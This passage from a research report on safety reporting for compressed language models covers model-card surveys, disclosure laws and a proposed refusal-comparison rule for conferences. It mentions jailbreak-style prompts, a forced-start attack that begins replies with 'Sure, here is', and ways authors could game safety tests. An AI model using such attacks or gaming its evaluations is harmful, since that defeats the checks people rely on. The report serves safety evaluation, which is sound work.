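(The researchers did not run a significance test on the second and last rows.)

The checklist may also have slightly improved reporting in general. Reporting was higher with the request for 29 of the 38 items, lower for six and the same for three. Most of these differences are small, though, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect big changes, such as a rise from 30 to 50 percent. The items that matter most for trusting an experiment were still rarely reported, and the request added three days to the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

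Hair and colleagues point to the lack of checking as a likely reason. Nobody at the journal compared completed checklists with the manuscripts, and papers went to peer review even if their authors had ignored two requests for the checklist. They cite evidence from a non-randomized comparison that reporting improved at ten Nature journals, relative to comparable journals, after the ten made a checklist mandatory at the first revision. They also suggest shorter lists, because even trained assessors often disagreed about whether a paper met an item.

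The result partly applies to machine-learning conferences, because they also rely on long forms that authors fill in about their own work. Two differences could make a safety question more effective. NeurIPS authors can see the questions while they are still working on the paper, whereas the PLOS ONE authors got theirs after submitting. A compression researcher who still has both models can also test their refusals later, whereas a biologist who didn't conceal the treatments from the assessors would have to repeat the work.

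Much of what the ARRIVE guidelines ask for is information that authors already have, such as the temperature of a room, yet they often left it out. A safety test takes new work and may produce an unwelcome result, so a checklist may be even less effective at getting safety results reported.

### Specific, visible and enforced

| Rule | What authors must provide | Who sees it | Consequence of leaving it out | Evidence of change |
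|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS code policy, 2019 | code for new algorithms | readers | none | large rise, cause uncertain |
| NLP checklist, 2020–2021 | answers on up to 19 items | reviewers | none for a "no" | possible rise, then little change |
| NeurIPS impact statement, 2020 | free text on good and bad effects | readers | unclear | no before-and-after measure |
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | 16 answers | readers | rejection without the form, usually none for a "no" | not yet measured |
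| Responsible NLP checklist, since EMNLP 2025 | answers on data, experiments and impact | readers | possible rejection for misleading answers | not yet measured |
| NeurIPS dataset metadata, 2026 | a valid file with required fields | reviewers | possible rejection | not yet measured |
| ARRIVE request, 2015 | page numbers for each item | the journal | none after two requests | one of 38 items clearly improved |

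Specific checklist items help because anyone can check whether a paper links to code, while two readers may disagree about whether it discusses its impact adequately. But specificity isn't enough, since more than nine in ten papers in the ARRIVE trial failed to explain the number of animals used, an item about as specific as one can be.

Penalties don't seem essential either, since code sharing rose so much without them. But code had the advantage that reviewers wanted it. In 3,881 responses at NeurIPS 2019, reviewers of papers without code said they wished it had been available. Nobody has shown a comparable demand for safety tests among reviewers of compression papers, so a voluntary safety question might be less successful.

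A conference could test directly whether a checklist question changes papers. According to the NeurIPS handbook, the program chairs run randomized experiments on the review process, and one of these could add a safety question to the checklist for a randomly chosen half of compression papers. If 5 percent of such papers now report a refusal or bias test, about 75 papers in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 20 percent. The researchers would have to count the tests reported in the papers, not the "yes" answers on the checklist.

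## Surveys of model cards and developer disclosures

Someone who downloads a compressed model is more likely to read its model card than the paper behind its method or that paper's conference checklist. A model card is published with a model and describes its uses, tests and limits. Model cards spread as a voluntary norm, and nearly every popular model now has one. But developers fill them in very unevenly, and surveys have hardly looked at the cards of compressed versions.

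### The call for results by group

Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a fairness conference in 2019, that every released model come with a model card. This short document would report test results separately for groups defined by race, sex or skin type, for example, and for combinations of these. They cited medicine as a precedent, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trials to break down results by age, race and gender since 1998.

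Results for combinations of attributes matter because differences in error rates can cancel out when each attribute is reported separately. Suppose a face classifier misclassifies 2 percent of light-skinned men and of dark-skinned women, but 10 percent of dark-skinned men and of light-skinned women. If the four groups are equally large, the error rate is 6 percent for men, women, light-skinned people and dark-skinned people.

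*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the model card proposal, including one for the test data and one for results by group. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two sample cards, for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Each card describes only one model, so a reader would need the baseline's card as well to detect a safety regression. In the blond-hair experiment, a card for the pruned model would have shown the uneven errors, but not that pruning had changed them.

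### What developers had filled in by 2022

Most model cards are on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, or 42.8 percent (the paper prints 44.2). The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

The team used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

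| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The team sorted the sentences in evaluation sections by topic and found that only 26.9 percent of these sections presented any results. Since 15.4 percent of cards had an evaluation section, about 4 percent of all cards presented results, though that figure may be too low if the method missed results in tables. The results that developers did give tended to cover a whole test set, so most lacked the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for.

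Tools that train a model and draft part of its model card generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Over time, developers filled in the training and environmental sections more often and all the other sections less often. This suggests that a field is more likely to become common if a tool fills it in.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects how much people use a model. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models whose cards the team didn't change. Developers therefore have some incentive to write a card, though 40 minutes wouldn't be enough to run and check a new safety test.

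### Keywords, fields and tests

Two surveys seem to describe safety documentation very differently. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each.

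| Survey | What it counted | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | any model card | 500 | 99.6% |
| Chae and colleagues | "safety-specific fields" | 500 | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | a field for safety risk assessment | 97,940 | 9.76% |

Part of the gap between 75 and 10 percent is probably due to sampling, since one sample covers only the most popular models. The two teams also counted different things.

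Chae and colleagues describe their safety measure as a keyword search, so the 75.2 percent is probably the share of cards that contained at least one keyword. They drew the keywords from a US government list of AI risks, and many also have uses unrelated to safety. "Capabilities" counts toward both information security and chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, the two most common categories (288 and 256 of the 500 models). "Availability", "environment" and "interact" are also on the list, but "refuse", "jailbreak" and "safety" are not. The search can therefore count a card with no safety content and miss one that reports a real safety test.

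| Sentence in an imaginary card | Contains a keyword? | Reports a safety test? |
|---|---|---|
| "This model has strong coding capabilities." | yes | no |
| "This model may produce dangerous content." | yes | no |
| "On AdvBench, this 4-bit build refused 495 of 520 requests and the original refused 501." | no | yes |

Chae and colleagues recognize the second problem in this table, criticizing model cards that warn of harmful content in general terms without explaining what was tested or under which conditions safety fails.

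Erfan and colleagues used a program that reads a model's page and sorts the information into a standard list of fields, called an AI bill of materials. The program found a safety risk assessment for 9,555 models. Requiring a filled field is stricter than requiring a keyword, but a filled field can still lack meaningful content. In the same study, 99.99 percent of models had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22 percent) were more than placeholder text.

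The program can also miss information in the cards. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Liang and colleagues had found enough sections on intended use in 2022 to analyze them by topic. Erfan and colleagues warn that the program's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The true share of cards that discuss safety risks could therefore be higher than 9.76 percent. The share that report a safety test could be lower than that figure, but neither survey counted tests.

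By the study's counts, about 20 percent of models with a linked paper had the safety field, compared with 8 percent of those without one. Researchers who publish a paper alongside a model seem to document its risks more often than other developers, but still in a minority of cases.

### Popularity and depth

Chae and colleagues found no useful link between how often a model was downloaded and how much safety information it provided, though one might expect a link if users wanted that information. Among their 500 models, downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the number of safety-related keywords. The developer mattered more, with many keywords in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. The weaknesses of the keyword list also affect these results.

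In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a sample of 66,909 and found that the popular ones had longer cards. When they ranked models by downloads, the median was 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. This seems to contradict the result from Chae and colleagues, who compared only models at the very top of the popularity scale. Wu, Yang and colleagues included far less popular models, and they counted all words, not just those about safety. Both results can be true if the extra text in popular models' cards is mostly about something else, such as code examples and links.

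### The cards of compressed copies

Many of the models people share are compressed copies. Figures from Wu, Yang and colleagues imply that more than a quarter of the Hugging Face models in their sample were quantized. Only 14.7 percent of the models with the most user "likes" were quantized, compared with 31.1 percent of the less liked ones, but the difference between more and less downloaded models was negligible. Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest that people use quantized copies as convenient versions of a model they already know. If so, many users probably also assume that what they know about the original's safety applies to the copy.

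*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of how copies relate to originals, tracing family trees among 1.86 million models. About 67 percent of the models had a card. Where both a derived model and its parent had one, the derived model's card was on average about half as long. Around 30 percent of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", but this wording appeared on fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), not on quantized copies. The publishers of quantized copies, or their tools, must have produced the text in some other way, and copying from the original's card is an obvious possibility.

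The results of Erfan and colleagues are consistent with publishers copying text from the original model's card. In their study, 269 models had the highest completeness score, and a large share of these were in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses for quantized models. A publisher who pasted in the original model's limitations section would earn the same points as a developer who wrote one after testing the quantized model. Nobody has checked how often publishers copy these sections.

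The publishers of these copies include the original developers, companies such as Red Hat AI and many volunteers. One family tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantized copies. Laufer and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 came from IBM itself.

Whether a card's results come from the original model or the quantized copy matters in practice. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, had lost most of the original's refusals. If the publisher of such a build copied the original's refusal rate into its card without stating the precision at which it was measured, readers would assume it applied to the build they were downloading.

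None of these surveys recorded whether the cards of compressed copies repeat the original's results, or whether they name the precision used for each test. Singh's audit came closest because it included some model cards, but it covered only accuracy. The 13 Granite copies would be a convenient place to start, because a researcher could check all their cards against one original. Publishers using the safety card template that Chae and colleagues propose would state whether they had compared the model's safety with that of its base model.

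### Is the gap peculiar to efficiency research?

The large AI companies also report safety results less consistently than capability results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked seven leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, for published results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and related topics, such as BBQ for bias and HarmBench for harmful requests. Of the 63 possible results in each group, the developers had published 36 for capability and 5 for safety and related topics. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety and related benchmarks.

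A model with a blank in this comparison may still have been tested. Stanford HAI points out that these companies run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. For example, a company that measured refusal only on its own private prompts would have a blank for HarmBench.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a broader measure, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each disclosed about its main model. The average score was 40.69, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. The companies met 40 percent of the capability indicators and 32 percent of the risk indicators. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none of the risk indicators.

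The gap between 40 and 32 percent is much smaller than the gap between 36 results and 5 because the index includes credit for disclosures that don't use a shared benchmark. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to reproduce them.

The average score was much higher in 2024, at 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. For 2025 the team changed the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered the information itself for six companies. Some of the drop is real, because several companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

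Weak safety reporting is therefore a general problem that efficiency research didn't create. But large companies usually publish some evidence about risks, even if it is hard to compare or check, whereas the efficiency papers described earlier often include no safety results. A large company has probably also run more unpublished tests than a volunteer who quantizes a model at home.

Stanford HAI attributes some of the missing disclosures to the difficulty of choosing a universal measure of fairness, since a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Efficiency researchers have an advantage here, because they can report whether compressing a model increased its bias without deciding how much bias is acceptable.

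### Disclosure laws

Two laws now require some AI developers to publish or share safety information, but neither clearly covers someone who compresses another developer's model. Chae and colleagues summarize both laws.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines them as developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Chae and colleagues note that this definition excludes most openly shared models, because only a few models, all of them closed, are known or expected to exceed the training threshold.

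A volunteer who quantizes a model would fail the revenue test, and compression itself takes very little computation. Running GPTQ's calibration text once through a model with 7 billion weights, at about two operations per weight for each token, takes

2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 262,144 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ operations

This is about 27 billion times less than the threshold. GPTQ needs further calculations to choose the rounded weights, but far too few to reach the threshold. A very large company that compressed its own frontier model might be covered, but the duty concerns catastrophic risks, so the company wouldn't have to report a bias score.

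Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. Models under a free and open-source license are exempt if their developers also publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

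Many compressed copies could qualify for the exemption. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, 61.4 percent had a permissive license such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. But a copy's license can be misleading. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 percent of derived models had a different license from their parent. The new license was usually more permissive and sometimes appeared to conflict with the parent's terms.

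For copies outside the exemption, the answer depends on whether someone who only compresses a model counts as its provider, which Chae and colleagues don't address. Even a publisher who did count as the provider might not have to test the compressed copy. According to Chae and colleagues, the documentation form that the European Commission issued for these duties covers training data, capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended use. They mention no comparison between a model and its compressed version.

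## Designing a reporting requirement and testing it on known regressions

Neither the NeurIPS checklist nor the laws in California and the EU clearly call for comparing a compressed model's safety with the original's. Several researchers have proposed reporting rules that come closer. Each proposal is incomplete, but together they cover most of what a workable rule would need.

### What researchers have proposed

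Singh proposes five lines for any claim that two models perform alike:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside net change.
4. State how many items the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the item-level results.

A paired equivalence test compares the two models item by item and checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin. An ordinary significance test only tests for a difference, so failing to find one on a small number of items is weak evidence that the difference is within the margin.

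Singh applies the lines to a comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on school mathematics. The usual report would give two accuracies, 74.28 and 73.70 percent. The longer report adds a 2-point margin, churn of 17.66 percent, and the number of questions used (1,000) and needed (2,730). Every added number comes from the same run, and readers can now see that the test was too small to support a claim of equivalence.

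The five lines would also work for refusal, because each reply can be scored as a refusal or not. But they don't specify what to test, so a paper could satisfy all five with a mathematics test alone.

Zeng and colleagues address that gap by reporting each kind of safety result separately. On their efficiency score, where a value above 1 counts as a benefit, one shortened-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.81 for harmful requests and 1.39 for multilingual questions. Reporting only the average, 1.10, would make a clear loss of safety look like a gain. They also ran each shortened-reasoning model and its original with the same prompts, settings and judge, and checked 513 of the safety labels against labels from humans and a second judge.

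In the August 2026 magazine article, Ferrara asks that every evaluation name the precision of the model it tested, and that evaluations include open-ended questions in several languages. The first request takes little effort to meet and is hard to object to. The second rested on the finding that compressed models pass short tests while stereotyping in longer answers, which Ferrara partly withdrew in a later paper. Ferrara also warns against requiring any particular remedy. Prompting a model to reason before answering roughly halved the stereotyping in some model families and had no effect in others, which is a good reason for a rule to require measurements and leave the choice of fixes to authors.

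The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose for shared models mainly covers a model's heritage (the earlier models and synthetic data that shaped it), where its safety behavior came from, and safety tests that someone else could repeat. For a compressed copy, heritage matters most because it shows which original to compare the copy with.

The most detailed proposal for a conference comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Authors would list every claim that a highly capable model is safe enough, along with the evidence needed to check it. They would then choose one of three tiers of disclosure:

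- **Public:** anyone can see the prompts, code and scoring rules.
- **Controlled:** a confidential panel or approved auditors can see them.
- **Restricted:** no outsider can see them, and the authors must weaken the claim accordingly.

This proposal covers only the claims that authors make. A compression paper with no safety results makes no safety claim, so its authors would have nothing to list. A conference that applied the same approach to efficiency research could even discourage safety testing, because only authors who reported a safety result would face the extra work.

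Two ideas from Vishwarupe and colleagues are still useful here. Whether their rule covers a paper depends partly on what the paper contains, so one that reports a test of, say, autonomous cyberattack ability is covered whatever the result. They also tie the strength of a claim to the strength of the evidence that others can check.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) suggests that such tests fit into a method paper. It reports four sets of safety tests, including one with harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. Safety was an obvious thing to measure in this case because the paper's method is meant to protect it. One of the four sets is SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test on which a Llama model scored the same with and without its refusals.

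### An illustrative rule

The rule below combines these proposals. It is an illustration, and no conference has adopted it.

| Line | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Scope | applies to any paper that tests a cheaper version of a chat model, whether the method changes weights, cache, active experts or length of reasoning |
| Build | method, measured bits per weight, calibration data and random seed, software version, chat template, decoding settings |
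| Baseline | the original model in the same software with the same settings |
| Prompts | a fixed list of harmful requests and a fixed list of harmless ones that resemble them |
| Capability | at least one ability test on the same build |
| Changes | for each list and each build, the number of changes in each direction, the churn, and the net change with a 90 percent interval |
| Judge | its name and version, and how often it agrees with people who don't know which model wrote the reply |
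| Margin | the largest acceptable difference, fixed before the test |
| Labels | a public file with each prompt's identifier and both models' labels |

Researchers whose work is purely theoretical could claim an exemption by stating that they tested no model. Those who tested only base models, which have had no safety training, could skip the refusal tests by saying so. That exemption would not apply if a paper included results for a chat model, as *LLMCBench* did.

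The judge would sort replies into refusals, harmful answers and failed attempts. To check the judge, authors could use a design from Kaya, in which people label every pair where the judge gave the two replies different labels, plus 25 random pairs from each of the two groups where its labels match. Weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. This design concentrates the labeling on the prompts that produce the measured change.

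The label file can leave out the harmful replies, so most compression researchers could publish it without the confidential panel that frontier safety claims may require.

Here is an invented entry for 500 harmful requests. The baseline refused 470 and the build refused 452. On 30 prompts only the baseline refused, and on 12 only the build did. Churn is 42 / 500, or 8.4 percent, and the net change is −3.6 points, with a 90 percent interval from −5.7 to −1.5. With a 5-point margin, the authors would have to report that the build refuses less often and that the loss might exceed the margin. An ordinary results table would show only 94.0 and 90.4 percent, without the churn or the interval.

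### How many prompts the test needs

Each prompt scores −1 if the build stopped refusing it, +1 if the build started refusing it, and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the net change. If the true net change is zero, the variance of a single score equals the churn p, because the squared score is 1 for a changed prompt and 0 for an unchanged one. The standard error of the net change over n prompts is then √(p / n).

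The build passes if the whole 90 percent interval lies between −m and +m, where m is the margin. That requires the measured net change to be smaller in size than

m − z_a × √(p / n), with z_a = 1.645

If the two models truly refuse equally often, the chance of passing is

2 × Φ( m / √(p / n) − z_a ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For an 80 percent chance, Φ must equal 0.9, so the expression in brackets must equal 1.2816. Calling that value z_b and solving for n gives

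n = (z_a + z_b)² × p / m²

Singh uses the same formula with z_b = 0.8416, the value at which Φ equals 0.8. A test planned this way has only a 60 percent chance of passing when nothing has changed (2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6). The interval can extend past the margin at either end, and this z_b allows a 20 percent chance of failure at each, when 20 percent should cover both. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, splits the allowance for failure between the two ends, and the medical-statistics text *Some theory on equivalence trials* derives the same result. In the appendices, Singh correctly defends the choice of z_a but doesn't discuss z_b.

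| Churn | Margin | Prompts with z_b = 0.8416 | Prompts with z_b = 1.2816 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 248 | 343 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,546 | 2,142 |
| 20% | 5 points | 495 | 686 |
| 20% | 2 points | 3,092 | 4,283 |

The standard value raises every requirement by almost 40 percent. The ten claims in Singh's audit that had large enough tests still do. Only the GPTQ paper's status changes. It had depended on the assumed churn, but the paper's 1,838 items now fall short even at the lower-quartile churn, which would require about 1,890.

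Singh's numbers are right only when authors want to claim that refusal did not fall by more than the margin, without ruling out a rise. Only one end of the interval matters then, so 0.8416 is the correct value. Lakens describes this one-sided version. It would be sensible for harmful requests, because the list of harmless prompts catches a build that refuses too much.

These counts hold only if the two models truly refuse equally often. If they differ, the test needs more prompts because there is less room for random error. Suppose a build truly refuses 2 points less often and the margin is 5. The true difference is then only 3 points from the limit, so with 10 percent churn the test needs about 690 prompts for an 80 percent chance of passing, twice as many as before. (The other limit is now too far away to matter, so 0.8416 is the right value again.) As the true loss approaches the margin,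 the number of prompts needed grows without bound.

Ready-made calculators handle this by subtracting the expected difference from the margin. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for animal disease research, still uses the larger z_b, which would give a cautious 952 prompts here. In an example from *Independent sample T-test*, part of the documentation for the power-analysis program PAMLj, an expected difference of half the margin requires 857 observations, while the formula would give 215 if no difference were expected.

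The AdvBench list has 520 prompts, which is enough for a 5-point margin as long as churn stays below about 15 percent. For a 2-point margin, churn would have to stay below 2.5 percent, and even Kaya's 8-bit builds exceeded that. A conference that wanted a default margin could therefore start with 5 points, as Kaya did. Authors won't know the churn in advance, so they should run a small pilot or plan for 20 percent. The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, so it underestimates how many are needed when many of them are nearly identical.

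### What the rule would have caught

Most of the regressions measured so far would show up under at least one line of the rule. The last column shows what a reader would see without that line.

| Measured case | Line that exposes it | What a reader would otherwise see |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ lost 44 to 68 points of refusal | harmful prompts | better quality scores |
| Qwen3-8B with shortened reasoning gave 10 points fewer safe replies | harmful prompts | better multilingual accuracy |
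| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits refused more harmless prompts written like jailbreaks | harmless prompts | a safer model |
| Reasoning models with SnapKV refused less but often failed to finish harmful answers | capability, judge | a safer model |
| Mistral-7B with a 3-bit cache changed its response to 114 of 520 requests | changes | a refusal rate up by 0.4 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with one 8-bit cache format in vLLM lost 30 percent of its refusals | build | an "8-bit" cache, usually harmless |
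| Qwen2.5 7B at 2 bits lost 12 points of refusal by keywords and 4 by a judge model | judge | a loss about three times too large |

In the most extreme case, Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, reporting the baseline would have separated the effect of quantization from that of the change in software. Singh's results suggest that such details matter. On one small uncompressed model, changing the test's settings altered the correctness of 21 to 46 percent of answers, about 0.8 to 1.6 times as many as quantization did. One of these changes, turning off the chat template that marks where each speaker's turn begins, raised the model's score on a general-knowledge quiz by 4.5 points. The experiment measured only accuracy on a single model, but refusal could easily be as sensitive.

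Reporting each build separately also matters because an average can hide changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports a steady average for over-refusal, but at 4 bits four of the eight models had changed significantly, two in each direction. At 8 bits no model changed significantly, and the largest shift was 3.6 points.

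Mistral's 3-bit cache has a 90 percent interval of about −3.0 to +3.8 points, so it would pass a 5-point equivalence test even though it newly answered 56 harmful requests. Papers therefore need to report churn alongside the test result and give readers a baseline for judging it. Authors could include the churn of a very mild build, as Kaya did with 8-bit weights. Mistral's 3-bit cache flipped about six times as many refusals as its 8-bit cache, so the instability is more than the usual noise.

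### What it would have missed

The rule has no test for bias, so it would have missed the pruned Mistral model whose stereotyped answers nearly doubled. That regression is too large to leave out. The rule should add a tenth line for the bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions. Base models can be scored on these questions too, so their exemption would then cover only refusal.

The rule would also have missed the blond-hair experiment, because an image classifier isn't a chat model. Researchers who compress classifiers would need a different rule, probably one that requires error rates by group. I would keep the two rules on separate forms, because a longer form would be harder to complete and check.

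Some safety losses appear only under a particular kind of attack, so no fixed list of prompts will reveal them all. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B got worse when the start of its reply was forced, but not on ordinary jailbreak prompts. A standard attack might not have revealed this loss either. Starting every reply with "Sure, here is" raised compliance by 4.3 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

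A 5-point margin can also be too generous when harmful replies are rare. In the paper on fractional power-of-two quantization, unsafe replies from one Llama model rose from 20 to about 31 of 520. If churn was 5 percent, the 90 percent interval for the increase would run from about 0.6 to 3.8 points, well inside the margin, even though the quantized build gave about 50 percent more unsafe replies than the original. For a model that almost always refuses, authors should declare a smaller margin. Low churn reduces the number of prompts this requires. At 3 percent churn, a 2-point margin needs about 640 prompts.

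It is less clear whether the minimum should include open-ended questions about stereotypes. Leaving them out seems reasonable for now, because builds at 4 bits or more changed little in Ferrara's later results. They would be worth adding for builds below 3 bits, or for a paper that claims to preserve the quality of long answers.

### Objections to making it mandatory

At the speeds and prices used earlier, a test with 343 harmful and 343 harmless prompts would take about 13 minutes for the build and 37 for the slower baseline, and labelling the replies would cost about $41. Checking some of the labels by hand would take longer. This would be a burden for a small group with 21 builds to test. The simplest solution is to require the full test only for the builds behind the paper's main claims. Researchers would have to name those builds before seeing the safety results, so that they couldn't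 choose the ones that did best.

A related complaint is that most authors would be testing for a problem they don't have, since many 4-bit builds show little or no loss of refusal. But authors can't tell in advance whether their build is one of them. Kaya found that neither bits per weight nor the fit to ordinary text predicted which builds would change, and concluded that each one has to be compared with its original.

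Authors could game the requirement by choosing a wide margin, an easy list of prompts or a lenient judge. The choice of margin can change a verdict, as the count that Singh withdrew from the audit shows. A conference can limit this by setting a default margin and list of prompts and asking authors to justify any departure. If authors release their labels, others can also apply a different margin.

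A subtler way to game the test would be to include its prompts in the calibration data, so that the build keeps exactly the refusals being measured. Ordinary contamination, where the original model saw the prompts in training, is less of a problem. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* points out that both versions share it, so it biases the comparison only if quantization changes how the model answers memorized prompts. Calibrating on the test prompts affects only the build. The rule's requirement to name the calibration data makes this easier to catch, and a second list of prompts that authors don't see in advance would make it harder to do.

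**False assurance.** A passed test could encourage people to call a build safe, which I think is the most serious objection. Kaya's results show that a pass can depend on which labels are used. By the judge model's labels, two of the three 4-bit builds stayed within 5 points of their originals in the forced-start test. By the human labels, neither build could be shown to stay within that margin, because the intervals ran from −9.1 to +10.7 points for one and from −10.8 to +0.3 for the other.

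Authors should be allowed to claim only that they found no change above 5 points on a named list of prompts, according to a named judge. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the same principle to restricted evidence. This won't stop careless readers from reading more into the result. But people already assume, without any test, that a compressed model is as safe as the original. A narrow result should improve on that, provided nobody turns it into a "safe" label.

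Reviewers already have long forms to fill in, and few could check a judge's labels by hand. A program could check compliance with most of the rule by reading the label file, recalculating churn, net change and the interval, and reporting any mismatch with the paper. Reviewers would only have to decide whether an exemption was justified and whether the paper's wording matched the result. The program couldn't detect invented labels, so someone would have to rerun the test to catch them, perhaps for a random sample of accepted papers.

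### Conferences, software and repositories

Conferences have the clearest power, since they can reject a paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue for starting with NeurIPS because other conferences adopted its earlier rules on reproducibility and ethics. They suggest phasing in requirements, with disclosure labels and penalties that grow over time. As a precedent, they cite the ACM, a large association of computing researchers, which awards papers separate badges for material that is available, reviewed or validated. A compression paper could similarly earn one label for releasing its results and another after someone else reproduces them.

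But the evidence on checklists gives little reason to expect that another question would help much if nobody checks the answers. A conference would do better to ask for the label file, because software can at least confirm that the file exists and matches the paper. Volunteers and companies publish most compressed copies without writing a paper, so conferences can't require them to report anything.

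Shared test software helps by making the right comparison the easiest one to run. Compression researchers tend to reuse the tests in earlier papers, so a refusal comparison that came with the usual accuracy tests might spread without a rule requiring it. Singh has released a package that calculates churn and sample sizes and runs equivalence tests. Singh also reports that the evaluation program the field already uses now includes another team's significance test for comparing two models. That test can detect a difference but can't establish equivalence. Adding an equivalence test to the program would be a modest step.

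A mistake in shared software can distort many papers at once. In one of Singh's runs, a standard scoring rule rejected 617 of 1,000 mathematics answers, but 336 of those were correct under a more tolerant rule. The model had put a dollar sign before its final number, which the standard rule didn't accept. A shared refusal test could have a similar fault, and a shared sample-size formula could use the wrong z_b. The software therefore needs a maintainer who checks the judge against human labels whenever new kinds of models appear.

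Of the three, only model repositories such as Hugging Face can apply a requirement to volunteers' copies. They could require a compressed model's page to name the original model and state which build produced each safety result. Chae and colleagues note that the sections on bias, risks and limitations in standard card templates are optional and often thin, so an optional field would probably stay empty. A required field should accept "not tested", which would still give downloaders more information than most cards do now. Many volunteers lack the resources for a proper test and would otherwise be tempted to copy the original's results.

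| Route | What it can reach | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | new methods in papers | can refuse a paper | can't reach copies published without a paper |
| Shared software | anyone who runs the standard tests | makes matched comparisons easy | spreads its own errors |
| Repositories | published builds, including volunteers' | can link each copy to its original | can check that a field is filled, not that it is true |

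The standard test software should probably come first. Without it, hundreds of authors would have to build their own refusal tests to meet a conference rule, and their results would be hard to compare. Once the software exists, a conference could require authors to submit its output file, starting with papers that call a compressed chat model "near-lossless" or equivalent to the original. Repositories could add a field naming the tested build now, since it requires no new experiment.
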